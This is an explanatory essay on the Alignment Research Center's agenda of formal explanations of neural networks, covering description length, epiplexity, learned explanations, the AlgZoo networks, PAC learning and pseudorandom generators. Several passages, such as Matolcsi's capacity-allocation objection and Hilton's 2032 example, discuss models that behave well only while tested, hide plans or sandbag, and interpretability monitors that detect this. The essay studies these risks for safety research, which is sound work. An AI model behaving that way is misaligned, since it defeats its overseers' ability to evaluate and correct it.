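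ARC's example also contains such a choice. Noticing the last OR gate takes 1 bit only because ARC assumes that AND and OR were equally likely. Neural networks require many more such choices. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) calls it a key challenge that the minimum length depends on a potentially arbitrary prior over weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) adds that one has to round the weights to some precision before coding them, and that this precision affects the balance between the two parts of the description. Prequential coding avoids both problems by predicting each data item from the earlier ones, without writing down the model. ARC can't use this method if it wants to give the explanation to an estimator.

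If people disagree only about which of a few languages to use, the problem is small. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* shows how to combine nine codes by first stating which gives the shortest description, which adds log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. People still have to choose the candidate languages, and someone who chose them after seeing the network could include one that made a favourite explanation look short. But they can choose them once for all networks.

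### Short programs that take too long

No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Running all the shorter programs to see what they print doesn't work, because some never stop and there is no general way to tell which. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) explains that a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that each formal system has a limit above which it can't prove the complexity of any particular string. This limit is often no more than a few thousand bits, far less than the information in a large network.

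Comparing two explanations only requires knowing how long each one is and how much it leaves unexplained. But when the best explanation found so far leaves a lot unexplained, nobody can be sure whether a better one exists.

A more serious problem is that Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go entirely by playing against itself. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained a network for each game for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, using 5,000 specialized processors to play the games and another 64 to train the network. Each network has tens of millions of parameters. But the rules of chess take only a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is a short program, so in principle this code and a random seed describe the trained network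 completely.

This description is nearly useless as an explanation. Someone who wants to know how often the chess network loses from a certain kind of position can't get the answer by reading the training code. They would have to repeat the training, which involved about 2.9 billion positions, and then play some games. Playing the games with the existing network would take much less computation. Perfect chess also has a short description, a program that examines every possible continuation, but that program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board.

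The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) hope that every surprising behaviour has an explanation faces the same difficulty. In his account of ARC's agenda, Winer calls it a simple exercise to show that any strange property of a model lowers its Kolmogorov complexity. For example, suppose that a network's average output is ten standard deviations from the mean for random networks. If these averages follow a bell curve, about one random network in 2⁷⁶ is that unusual. One could list all the networks that are at least this unusual and specify the network by its place in the list, which would save about 76 bits. But using this description would require calculating the average output of every possible network, so it doesn't help estimate the average of this one.

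### Sophistication and time limits

Kolmogorov complexity also fails to separate structure from noise. A random string has nearly the highest possible complexity, although there is nothing to understand about it except that it is random. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in 1988, measures only the structure. A string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string is typical, meaning that giving its position in the set is close to the shortest way to pick it out.

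The 20 × 20 matrix built from row signs and column signs takes 400 bits to write out entry by entry, but it can also be specified by a short description of the set of such matrices plus 39 bits for its position in that set. Its sophistication is the length of the set's description alone, since only that description is needed for estimation.

Without a time limit, however, AlphaZero also has low sophistication, because its network is a typical result of running the training code with a random seed. Adding a time limit in the obvious way makes the measure useless. The usual definition divides a description into a program for the structure and data for the rest, and requires the program to halt on any data. This rules out a universal interpreter, which would run any program hidden in the data and so make every string look like noise. But if descriptions only have to work within a time limit,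 an interpreter that stops when time runs out meets the requirement. Finzi and colleagues prove that every string then has a sophistication below the same constant.

Finzi and colleagues avoid this by measuring a distribution of data instead of a single string. They consider only programs that can produce samples and calculate probabilities within the time limit, and find the one that gives the shortest two-part description on average. They call the length of this program "epiplexity". By this measure, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is almost pure noise to anyone with limited computing power, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity is not much more than the length of its seed.

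Epiplexity can be estimated by training neural networks and measuring how much information they absorb. In one experiment, networks had to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 on-or-off cells. One rule produced an easily predicted pattern with little information of any kind. Another produced a result that the networks couldn't learn to predict at all, so they absorbed almost nothing. A third produced a partly predictable result, and the networks kept learning more about it as training went on. The programs for the three rules were about equally short, so their lengths didn't indicate how much there was to learn.

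Winer cites this as recent formal work on the kind of measure ARC needs. Applying it to a single trained network would require specifying a distribution that the network came from, such as networks trained with different seeds. It also measures the amount of structure without putting that structure into a form an estimator can use.

For AlphaZero, Winer suggests that the advice might be a series of programs, starting with the short training code and continuing with programs that are progressively longer but faster to run. An estimator could then use the programs it has time to run. This would combine description length with running time, but the result would be more complicated than the single number that surprise accounting assigns.

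By 2026, ARC limited the length of explanations but no longer aimed for the shortest one. In a comment on Matolcsi's post *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher wrote that the explanation would leave out unimportant details without structure, and that the estimator would handle them by computing for longer.

The proposal for a series of programs is still a guess about what form the structure should take, because ARC has no fully understood nontrivial example to test it on. The circuit with eight inputs has a complete 23-bit explanation, but ARC built the pattern into the circuit and could check every input.

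## Learning explanations instead of writing them by hand

ARC could explain its eight-input circuit in 23 bits because its researchers had built the circuit. For a trained network, the explanation has to be found. The fourth premise is that a search or a training process can find it, whereas formalizing common sense depended on people writing down what they knew.

### Naive physics and Cyc

In 1979 Pat Hayes, one of the logicists McDermott later criticized, urged researchers to move beyond toy worlds and write down in logic a large part of what ordinary people know about the physical world. He called this naive physics. His own work focused on liquids, which are hard to describe because they have no shape of their own and can split, merge and soak into things.

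Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to cover all kinds of everyday knowledge. Its staff entered facts such as "people have to be awake to eat." In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By 2017 Cyc contained more than 24 million assertions, and people were still adding to it.

Nobody could write an explanation of a large neural network by hand. ARC expects the explanation of a network with a trillion parameters to contain roughly a trillion numbers, and a person writing one number per second would need about 32,000 years. But unlike Cyc's staff, ARC can score every proposed explanation by the error of its estimates, so a machine can try many explanations and keep the best.

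### Building the explanation during training

The basic matching sampling principle only requires that a suitable explanation exist. ARC's second version, called "train and explain", also requires a way to find one. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into a network's parameters, T(s). The seed determines the starting weights and the choice of training data at each step. A second algorithm, F, receives the same seed, so it can follow all of training, and produces the explanation F(s).

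ARC conjectures that every architecture M has an estimator G such that, for every T, there is an F that takes at most a constant multiple of T's running time. For every tolerance ε, G must again be mechanistic and take at most a constant multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs. Its error must satisfy

E_{c,s}[(G(T(s), F(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{T(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_{c,s}[Var_x(M_{T(s)}(c, x))].

The average now covers the seed as well as the context, so the estimator may do badly on a few unlucky training runs. The basic principle is the special case in which T and F have unlimited time, so T can find the worst possible parameters and F can find the most helpful explanation.

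If F takes as long as T, a company would pay twice as much for a model with an explanation as for the model alone. ARC considers this extra cost small if it avoids a catastrophe. But the conjecture allows any constant factor, and few companies would pay a thousand times as much.

F may also differ for each training algorithm, and someone has to design it. People would still do some work by hand, but they would write a learning algorithm, as they do elsewhere in machine learning, instead of the knowledge itself.

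The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) successes with random networks and formulas don't test this conjecture. If T returns random weights, F has no time to compute anything interesting, and its explanation might as well be empty. The problems in ARC's work on random products have no learned parameters.

### Obfuscated programs

Winer, in his account of the Alignment Research Center's agenda, explains why it might be impossible to wait until training has finished and then analyse the network, though this would be simpler. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that it still works but nobody can see how, which is called indistinguishability obfuscation. For example, suppose that one program adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. If someone pads them to the same size and obfuscates one of them, no fast algorithm can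 tell which it was.

If someone did this to a network's weights, a short explanation of how the network works might still exist, but nobody could recover it from the weights. A person who had watched the network being built would have seen the structure before it disappeared, so ARC plans to watch training. Winer says ARC considers watching training necessary for tools that can withstand a model built to defeat them.

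This is a worst-case argument, and nobody has shown that ordinary training obfuscates networks. It also creates a practical problem, because companies often adapt a base model that they trained earlier. If they can't repeat the original training exactly, F can't follow it. Matolcsi thought that ARC might have to ask such a company to train a new model from scratch.

### Explanations that nobody can verify

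Watching a network's training can reveal facts that we can't confirm from the finished network alone. Suppose the training algorithm draws 1,000 random functions, each mapping every ten-bit input to 0 or 1, and keeps the one that outputs 1 most often. A random function outputs 1 on about half of the 1,024 inputs, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The function the algorithm keeps will usually output 1 on about 55 percent.

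Someone who saw only the chosen function would estimate 50 percent. F had access to the selection process, so it can include in its explanation that the function is the best of 1,000. The estimator can then answer 55 percent and will typically be off by only about half a percentage point. But the estimator can't check that the function was the best, because the other 999 are no longer available. ARC allows such explanations because the estimates are accurate anyway.

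The conjecture implies this accuracy only for the training algorithm F was designed for. If ARC trained a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe, it would use F's explanations at every step, so the training algorithm would be different. The conjecture implies that some explaining algorithm works for the new training algorithm, but it need not be F. A final estimate from that explaining algorithm could show that the training had failed, but the conjecture doesn't imply that training against F's estimates will succeed. Mechanistic distillation, in which Wu and colleagues trained a tiny network on mechanistic estimates, didn't test this because it used no learned explanations.

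### Networks with a trained second layer

ARC's first serious attempt to explain a trained network deals with a two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random and whose second layer is trained by an ordinary method to match some target function. ARC asks whether an algorithm can use the record of training to produce a useful explanation in time proportional to the record's length.

ARC's proposed explanation consists of the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. F can easily update these coefficients because they depend linearly on the second-layer weights. For example, the linear part of ReLU(z) is z/2, so if a hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and has a second-layer weight of 2, it contributes 1 to the polynomial's coefficient of x₁. When a training step raises the weight to 2.4, F adds 0.2 to the coefficient. ARC believes F can learn all the coefficients it needs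 in this way.

In 2025, ARC could compute an average output from these coefficients by brute force, but only if the hidden layer was huge. It thought that an algorithm for large but not huge layers, once finished, might be so complex that it ran slower than sampling in practice.

This is the closest thing so far to a learned explanation in ARC's sense, but it is an easy case for F. The coefficients depend only on the weights, so one could also calculate them after training. The example therefore doesn't show that F could record structure that nobody could recover after training.

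### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks trained to perform simple algorithmic tasks, as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand neural networks completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that read a list of random numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest.

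The smallest network that ARC describes reads two numbers, a and b, and has two hidden neurons. It is easiest to understand through a perfect version that ARC wrote by hand. After the first number, the neurons' values are max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0). After the second, they are

max(b − a, 0) and max(a − b, 0).

With a = 3 and b = 1, the two neurons' values are first 3 and 0, then 0 and 2. Only the second neuron is active at the end, which means a is larger, so the network outputs the second position as the location of the second-largest number.

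The trained network works almost the same way, but where it should compare a and b equally, it weights them unequally by about 1 part in 2¹¹. This matters only when the two numbers are nearly equal. If one plots the pair (a, b) as a point in the plane, every direction from the origin is equally likely, and the network gives the wrong answer for directions that cover about 1/2¹¹ of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, so the estimated error rate is

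1/(2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1/13,000,

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC also applied surprise accounting to this explanation. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights adds 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions of the plane adds 4, and the near-equality in two other regions adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much optimization as training needed to find the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood.

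| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Mechanistic estimate | Accuracy of the best handmade version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling | 99% (with more neurons) |

The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so going through them one by one becomes impractical for long lists. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. ARC thinks it more or less understands this network, but is less sure than it is about the smallest one.

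The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, and ARC worked out what five of them do. Two of them keep track of the largest number so far. Suppose the list begins 2, 5, 3. After the 5, one neuron has a value of about 2, the old maximum, and the other about 3, the amount by which the 5 exceeds it. After the 3, their values are about 5 and 0. The other three of the five help calculate the maximum of all the numbers so far except one.

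Most of the remaining 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. Even for the five it understood, the descriptions are approximate, and ARC had no way to account for the errors. ARC understood enough to design a more accurate network by hand, but not enough to estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. It said that matching sampling's efficiency would be a major research breakthrough. Since one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggested testing a method on many copies of the network with noise added to their weights, or on networks trained from different seeds.

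People found these explanations by inspecting the weights, which is closer to how Cyc's staff worked than to what the fourth premise describes. ARC regards the analysis as a warm-up for methods that would find explanations automatically. Still, the 432-parameter network is less than 14 times the size of the one ARC more or less understands, and a trillion-parameter network is over two billion times the size of the 432-parameter one. If people have to find the explanations, ARC's project has little chance of scaling.

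### Capacity allocation

*Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommends Matolcsi's posts to readers who want to understand objections to ARC's plans. In the plan that Matolcsi knew, a search would build up an explanation piece by piece, with its compute limited to a fraction of that used for training. One objection is that the search might use all of this compute on matters such as the link between falling apples and the Moon's orbit, and never discover that the model was behaving well only to pass its tests.

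Matolcsi called this problem capacity allocation and thought that explaining anything interesting depended on solving it. A catastrophe detector might help, since one could work backwards from its output to the parts of the model that matter. But he knew of no plan for doing this.

One reader replied that ordinary training faces the same problem and solves it. A language model has too few parameters to memorize separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, so it learns something more general, but it does memorize that "Obama" follows "Barack". Nobody specifies which facts it should memorize and which it should generalize. If the search for explanations minimized a similar loss, it might make the same distinction. Matolcsi answered that training keeps whatever improves performance. A model's hidden plan to misbehave later may have no effect on its performance now, so a search that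 minimized a similar loss might never explain it.

As of 2026, ARC thinks it probably doesn't need capacity allocation for explanations, because it now wants a single explanation of all of a model's learned structure and leaves unstructured details to the estimator.

Requiring the search to capture all of a model's structure answers the objection, because the search then can't leave out the dangerous parts. But it also has to explain everything else, and ARC accepts that this makes its agenda look much more ambitious.

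The time limit on F is the remaining part of Matolcsi's worry. Training can find a rule that works without finding out why it works. Suppose training tries many rules, tests each on a million examples, and keeps one that never fails. F can check that the rule passed, but concluding from this that it will keep working is just sampling. F has to find the reason the rule works, and ARC's conjecture implies that it can do so in about as much time as training took to find the rule. The two-layer network is too simple to test this.

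Matolcsi wrote that he would be surprised and impressed by a single method that could explain several networks that perform different algorithmic tasks. AlgZoo's four families of networks would be a good place to try such a method.

### Learned tools without a formal theory

Even if machines can learn explanations, this may not help the case for formalizing them. Learning might make ARC's formal project unnecessary, just as it made formalizing common sense unnecessary for answering Winograd schema questions. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2011, which asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy, but if the last word is "small", "it" means the suitcase. Levesque hoped that programs would need commonsense knowledge to answer such questions. At a contest in 2016 the best program got 58 percent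 right. By 2019 a language model was getting about 90 percent right on the standard set of questions, without default rules or any theory of how to choose between extensions.

Anthropic already has tools that learn to explain networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a target model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. They trained only for accurate reconstruction, but the descriptions also became more informative and helped reveal cases where Claude Opus 4.6 recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so.

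This comes close to ARC's idea of an explanation. A machine learns a description, another program uses it, and the score is a number. But the training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they are, since the two models could come to give some words meanings that only they share.

Steinhardt has proposed a broader tool at Transluce, a research lab that studies AI oversight (*Foundation Models for Oversight*, 2026). The plan is to train a model using many experiments on another model and reward it for verified answers. The trained model would then answer questions in plain language, such as when the other model deliberately underperforms.

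Some of the largest groups studying the insides of neural networks have become less interested in complete explanations. Google DeepMind's team moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering during 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that it now favours work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text.

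Anthropic changed its approach partly out of urgency. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and the company has had to investigate real incidents. The change is therefore only moderate evidence that full explanations are out of reach. Anthropic also wanted explanations that people could read, which ARC doesn't require. But the learned tools work on frontier models, while ARC doesn't yet have an estimator that matches sampling on a network with 432 trained parameters.

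The comparison with common sense is weakest for rare events. A language model can learn what "it" refers to because ordinary text contains many examples, and people can check its answers. There are far fewer examples of catastrophes. A tool that learns from a model's observed behaviour has to assume that the model's unobserved behaviour is similar, which is the assumption ARC wants to avoid. Lindsey's team says that its tools aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Learned tools may well be sufficient for behaviour that is common enough to sample.

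AI systems could also help ARC directly by searching for estimators and for ways to learn explanations. ARC has been investing in infrastructure to prepare for systems that are even better at technical problems. Hilton and colleagues sometimes find it useful to ask AI systems for estimators that strictly beat sampling, but someone then has to judge whether each result is mechanistic.

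## PAC learning as a narrowing of the problem of induction

ARC forbids its estimators to assume that unseen inputs behave like seen ones, but most learning depends on that assumption. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what could justify it, a question philosophers call the problem of induction. Deduction can't, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience can't either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Philosophers still haven't agreed on an answer, but computer scientists built a successful mathematical theory of learning from examples by narrowing the problem to a precise question that captures part of it.

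### Valiant's definition

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, took computability theory as his model because it had turned the vague idea of mechanical calculation into mathematics. He counted a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming. People can recognize a table without being able to explain how, so he wanted a theory of learning that didn't require anyone to write the knowledge down.

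Valiant's learner receives random examples of a concept, drawn from any distribution. For some concepts, the learner may also ask an oracle whether a particular case is an example. A single adjustable number sets both the error allowed and the chance of failure. If it is 100, the learner must have at least a 99 percent probability of finding a program that misses at most 1 percent of the concept's examples and never accepts a non-example. The learner's running time may grow only polynomially.

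He illustrated the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose there are 10 types of marble, some perhaps very rare. A sample of about 2,900 marbles has a more than 99 percent chance of including types that together make up at least 99 percent of the urn, however many marbles it holds. The sample may miss several types, but only if they are rare.

Later researchers separated the two uses of Valiant's number and allowed errors in both directions. The result is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. It starts with a fixed but unknown distribution D over inputs and a hypothesis class H, a set of rules that each label every input 0 or 1. One rule c in H gives the true labels. The learner sees m independent random inputs from D with their labels, and returns a rule h. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution:

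error(h) = P_{x∼D}[h(x) ≠ c(x)].

An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules H if, for every distribution D over inputs, every target rule c in H, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a rule whose error is at most ε. The number of examples and the running time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The guarantee holds for every D and c, but the error is an average over inputs, as in ARC's work.

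### The bound for a finite class

If H is finite, a short proof gives the number of examples that a learner needs. Suppose that the learner returns any rule that fits all m examples, and call a rule bad if its error is greater than ε. A bad rule labels one random example correctly with a probability below 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with a probability below

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ e^(−εm).

There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

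m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every bad rule makes at least one mistake on that many examples, so any rule that still fits them all is good enough.

Take rules about 10 Boolean variables that are conjunctions, such as "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0". A conjunction can require each variable to be 1, require it to be 0, or ignore it, which gives 3¹⁰ possibilities. Adding the rule that never accepts anything makes |H| = 3¹⁰ + 1 = 59,050. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent confidence, the bound is

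(ln 59,050 + ln 20)/0.1 ≈ (10.99 + 3.00)/0.1 ≈ 139.8,

so 140 examples are enough. Doubling the number of rules in the class would add only about seven.

A simple algorithm finds a conjunction that fits. It starts by requiring every variable to be both 1 and 0, and drops each requirement that an example labelled 1 violates. Suppose there are three variables and the true rule is "x₁ is 1 and x₃ is 0". The example 110 removes the requirements that x₁ be 0, x₂ be 0 and x₃ be 1. The example 100 then removes the requirement that x₂ be 1, which leaves the true rule. Valiant proved that the same method works for k-CNF formulas for any fixed k.

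The restriction to conjunctions is essential. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to label the 1,024 possible inputs, and if H contained them all, the bound would be 7,128 examples, about seven times the number of inputs. For any unseen input, half of the rules that fit the data would give 1 and half would give 0, so a learner could only memorize the examples.

Learning can be impractical even when the class is small enough, because the bound applies to the number of examples, not to computing time. Describing a circuit with 1,000 gates takes roughly 24,000 bits, so fewer than 200,000 examples would be enough to limit the error to 10 percent. But finding a circuit that fits them may be infeasible. Valiant pointed out that if a cipher is secure against attackers who can see the encryption of any message they choose, no efficient algorithm can learn its encryption function, even though a small circuit computes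 it.

### What the narrowing gave up

PAC learning gives no account of which hypothesis class is right. If the true rule isn't in H, a learner that picks the rule in H with the fewest mistakes on the examples still has a weaker guarantee. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) states that this learner's expected error exceeds that of the best rule in H by at most √(ln|H|/(2m)). For the conjunctions, 550 examples bring this excess below 0.1. But if the best conjunction is wrong 40 percent of the time, the learner may still be wrong nearly as often as if it guessed at random.

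The guarantee also no longer holds if the distribution changes. A rule with an error of 0.1 could be wrong about every later input if they all come from the tenth that it mislabels. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. No number of examples from earlier years can rule this out.

PAC learning does not answer Hume's question of whether we may expect the future to resemble the past. It assumes that resemblance by treating past and future examples as independent draws from one distribution. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, call this a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption. Valiant asked instead how much we can learn, and how fast, if the future does resemble the past.

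ARC's basic question needs no such assumption, because it specifies the distribution of inputs. ARC does face Hume's problem when it has to learn the distribution from real data.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems, which count against the idea that a better theory could choose the hypothesis class for us. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate them with someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 methods of guessing. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. Averaged over the histories, every method is wrong half the time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

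Another version drops the assumption that all possibilities are equally likely. Suppose a learner sees 512 examples drawn uniformly at random from the same 1,024 inputs, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen. If the labels were random, the learner would mislabel half of the unseen inputs on average, so its expected error would be at least 1/4. Some labelling must therefore give it an expected error of at least 1/4, yet a program that always returns that labelling makes no mistakes on it. So no learner that uses only data can succeed on every labelling where some other learner succeeds.

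Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and that picking the rule that fits the data best is therefore no more justified than picking the one that fits worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over every possible labelling amounts to assuming a random world, where learning is impossible, and that Wolpert gives no good reason for this assumption.

They also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class. For any class, picking the hypothesis that best fits the data leads to an error close to the lowest in the class, while picking the worst fit leads to one close to the highest. This is a good reason to pick the best fit. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise distinguishes this kind of justification, which is relative to a class, from an absolute justification, which no class can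 have.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that people still have to justify their choice of class, usually by appealing to earlier inferences that rest on further assumptions, so the original problem of induction returns. Their reply is still convincing as a defence of PAC guarantees. Someone with good reasons to choose conjunctions gains a great deal from knowing that 140 examples are enough, even if no theorem could supply those reasons.

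### The generalization gap for neural networks

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had already developed tools for extending such bounds to infinite classes. They replaced the number of rules with a measure of the class's flexibility, now called the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. A class can be learned with a guarantee that holds for every distribution only if its VC dimension is finite.

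For large neural networks, these bounds are usually too weak to be useful. A network with a million 32-bit weights belongs to a class of 2^32,000,000 possible networks, and the finite bound would require about 222 million examples for an error of 10 percent. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, has 50,000 training images. Yet networks with far more weights than training images still classify new images well.

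One hope was that training could reach only a small and simple part of the class. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues ruled out the simplest form of this idea in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the settings. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but on new images they were wrong 90 percent of the time, the same as random guessing among ten categories. With the real labels, the same kinds of network fitted the training images and did well on new ones. Turning off the usual techniques for discouraging complicated fits made them only slightly worse on new images.

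The class, the number of examples and the training error were the same in both cases, so a bound that depends only on these can't explain why one network generalizes and the other doesn't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that an informative bound must also depend on other factors, such as how far the trained network can be compressed or the training algorithm's bias.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that learning theory had suitable bounds all along. Instead of treating all rules alike, one chooses a prior P before seeing the data, which gives some rules more weight than others. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every rule h then satisfies

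error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

If P gives more weight to rules with short descriptions, the bound depends mainly on the size of the compressed network. If a network fits 50,000 images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 95 percent confidence its error on new images is at most 26 percent. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't normally be compressed below about 166,000 bits. Its bound is above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing, so this kind of bound does distinguish the two cases.

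Such bounds now cover large language models. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) gives informative bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, partly by counting tokens (words or parts of words) as data instead of whole documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) bounds the gap between training and test performance, and its bounds shrink as models grow. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) uses the features that each trained network has learned, and reports bounds orders of magnitude tighter than several earlier kinds.

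Sterkenburg and colleagues nevertheless consider the debate "far from settled". In the classical theory, a small class keeps training error close to true error whatever the data are like. The newer accounts rely on individual networks being simple, and simplicity depends on the language used to describe them. The compression bounds are theorems, but they are tight only if simple networks fit the data, and they don't explain why simple networks fit real data. Wilson's bounds can therefore certify that a particular network generalizes, but they don't fully explain why training produces such networks.

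The theorems of PAC learning remained true, but the original bounds became uninformative about the systems people most wanted to understand. ARC faces a similar risk, because its theorems about wide random networks could reveal little about trained ones.

### Commonsense reasoning as a learning problem

Several researchers have tried to narrow the problem of commonsense reasoning in the same way. Their results help show whether the older effort to formalize commonsense inference stalled because of its subject or because of how researchers framed it.

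Roni Khardon and Dan Roth proposed the Learning to Reason framework, in which a system learns from examples of the world and is judged by its answers to questions about that world. In *Learning to Reason*, Roth (1995) translated long-standing benchmark examples for nonmonotonic formalisms into problems of this kind, and proved that these problems have concise representations that a system can learn efficiently.

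The choice of representation also affects speed. Khardon and Roth (1995), in *Default-Reasoning with Models*, studied systems that reason from a stored set of complete situations instead of formulas. Such a system can handle parts of Reiter's default logic efficiently, including some cases where reasoning from formulas is intractable. Some of the difficulty evidently came from writing knowledge as formulas, though Gottlob's worst-case result still holds for the full logic.

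Valiant's later *Robust logics* describes a logic whose rules a system can learn from examples. Both learning and deduction take polynomial time, and no programmer has to make all the rules consistent. Its standard, PAC-Semantics, requires a statement to hold in most situations drawn from a distribution, not all. If two statements each hold in at least 99 percent of situations, anything that follows from them holds in at least 98 percent. The possible errors add up, so a proof that uses 100 such statements may guarantee nothing.

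A system doesn't even have to write the rules down. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) shows how to answer a query from explicit background knowledge and a set of partly hidden examples. Roughly, for each example, the system looks for a proof of the query, of limited size, from the background knowledge and the visible parts of the example. It then calculates the fraction of examples for which it finds one. With 600 examples, there is less than a 5 percent chance that this fraction overstates the true success rate by more than five percentage points.

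*Implicit Learning of Common Sense for Reasoning* (Juba 2013) proposes this as a way to use enormous bodies of commonsense knowledge despite occasional counterexamples. *Implicitly learning to reason in first order logic* extends the approach to a more expressive logic, which allows statements about all objects of a kind. The system in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning* (Juba 2019) does learn explicit rules, but only while searching for a proof that needs them, whereas Cyc's staff had to enter rules in advance.

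These results suggest that the framing caused a good part of the old failure. Given a distribution, whether a default is good enough is a question of fact, and exceptions no longer refute the default. If one bird in 1,000 is a penguin and all the others fly, "birds fly" is 99.9 percent accurate, and nobody has to list the exceptions.

But the rule is always wrong about penguins, and a random sample of 600 birds will more often than not contain none. The system can learn what to conclude about Tweety the penguin only if it sees examples of penguins or is told about them. Common sense is most useful in rare or entirely new situations, where a guarantee about the average case helps least.

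The evidence for the new framing is also mostly theoretical. Roth's benchmarks were small, and the systems that eventually did well on commonsense questions were language models, not learned logics with PAC guarantees. Someone would still have to specify a distribution of puzzles to turn McCarthy's missionaries and cannibals puzzle into a PAC problem.

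## Pseudorandomness and the random oracle model as accounts of assumed independence

PAC learning simply assumes that examples are independent, whereas cryptographers have to justify treating things as independent when they know they aren't. They need bits that behave like coin tosses, but a short secret and a fixed rule determine every bit the computer produces. ARC's presumption of independence similarly treats quantities inside a computation as unrelated, although the same inputs determine them all.

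### Pseudorandom generators

A generator G turns a random seed of n bits into a longer string of m bits. Programmers used to judge generators by a fixed list of statistical tests, and this went wrong. RANDU, a generator that IBM distributed in the 1960s, multiplied the last number by 65,539 and kept the remainder after division by 2³¹. Successive numbers look unrelated, but any three in a row satisfy

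xᵢ₊₂ = 6xᵢ₊₁ − 9xᵢ (mod 2³¹).

This is because 65,539 is 2¹⁶ + 3, and its square leaves the same remainder as 6 × 65,539 − 9. A simulation that took the numbers three at a time as coordinates would put every point on one of just 15 parallel planes.

In 1982 Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, replaced the list with every test that a computer can carry out efficiently. In Yao's version, a test T reads m bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is

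|P(T(G(s)) = 1) − P(T(u) = 1)|,

where s is a random seed and u is a string of m truly random bits. G is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than any power of 1/n as the seed gets longer.

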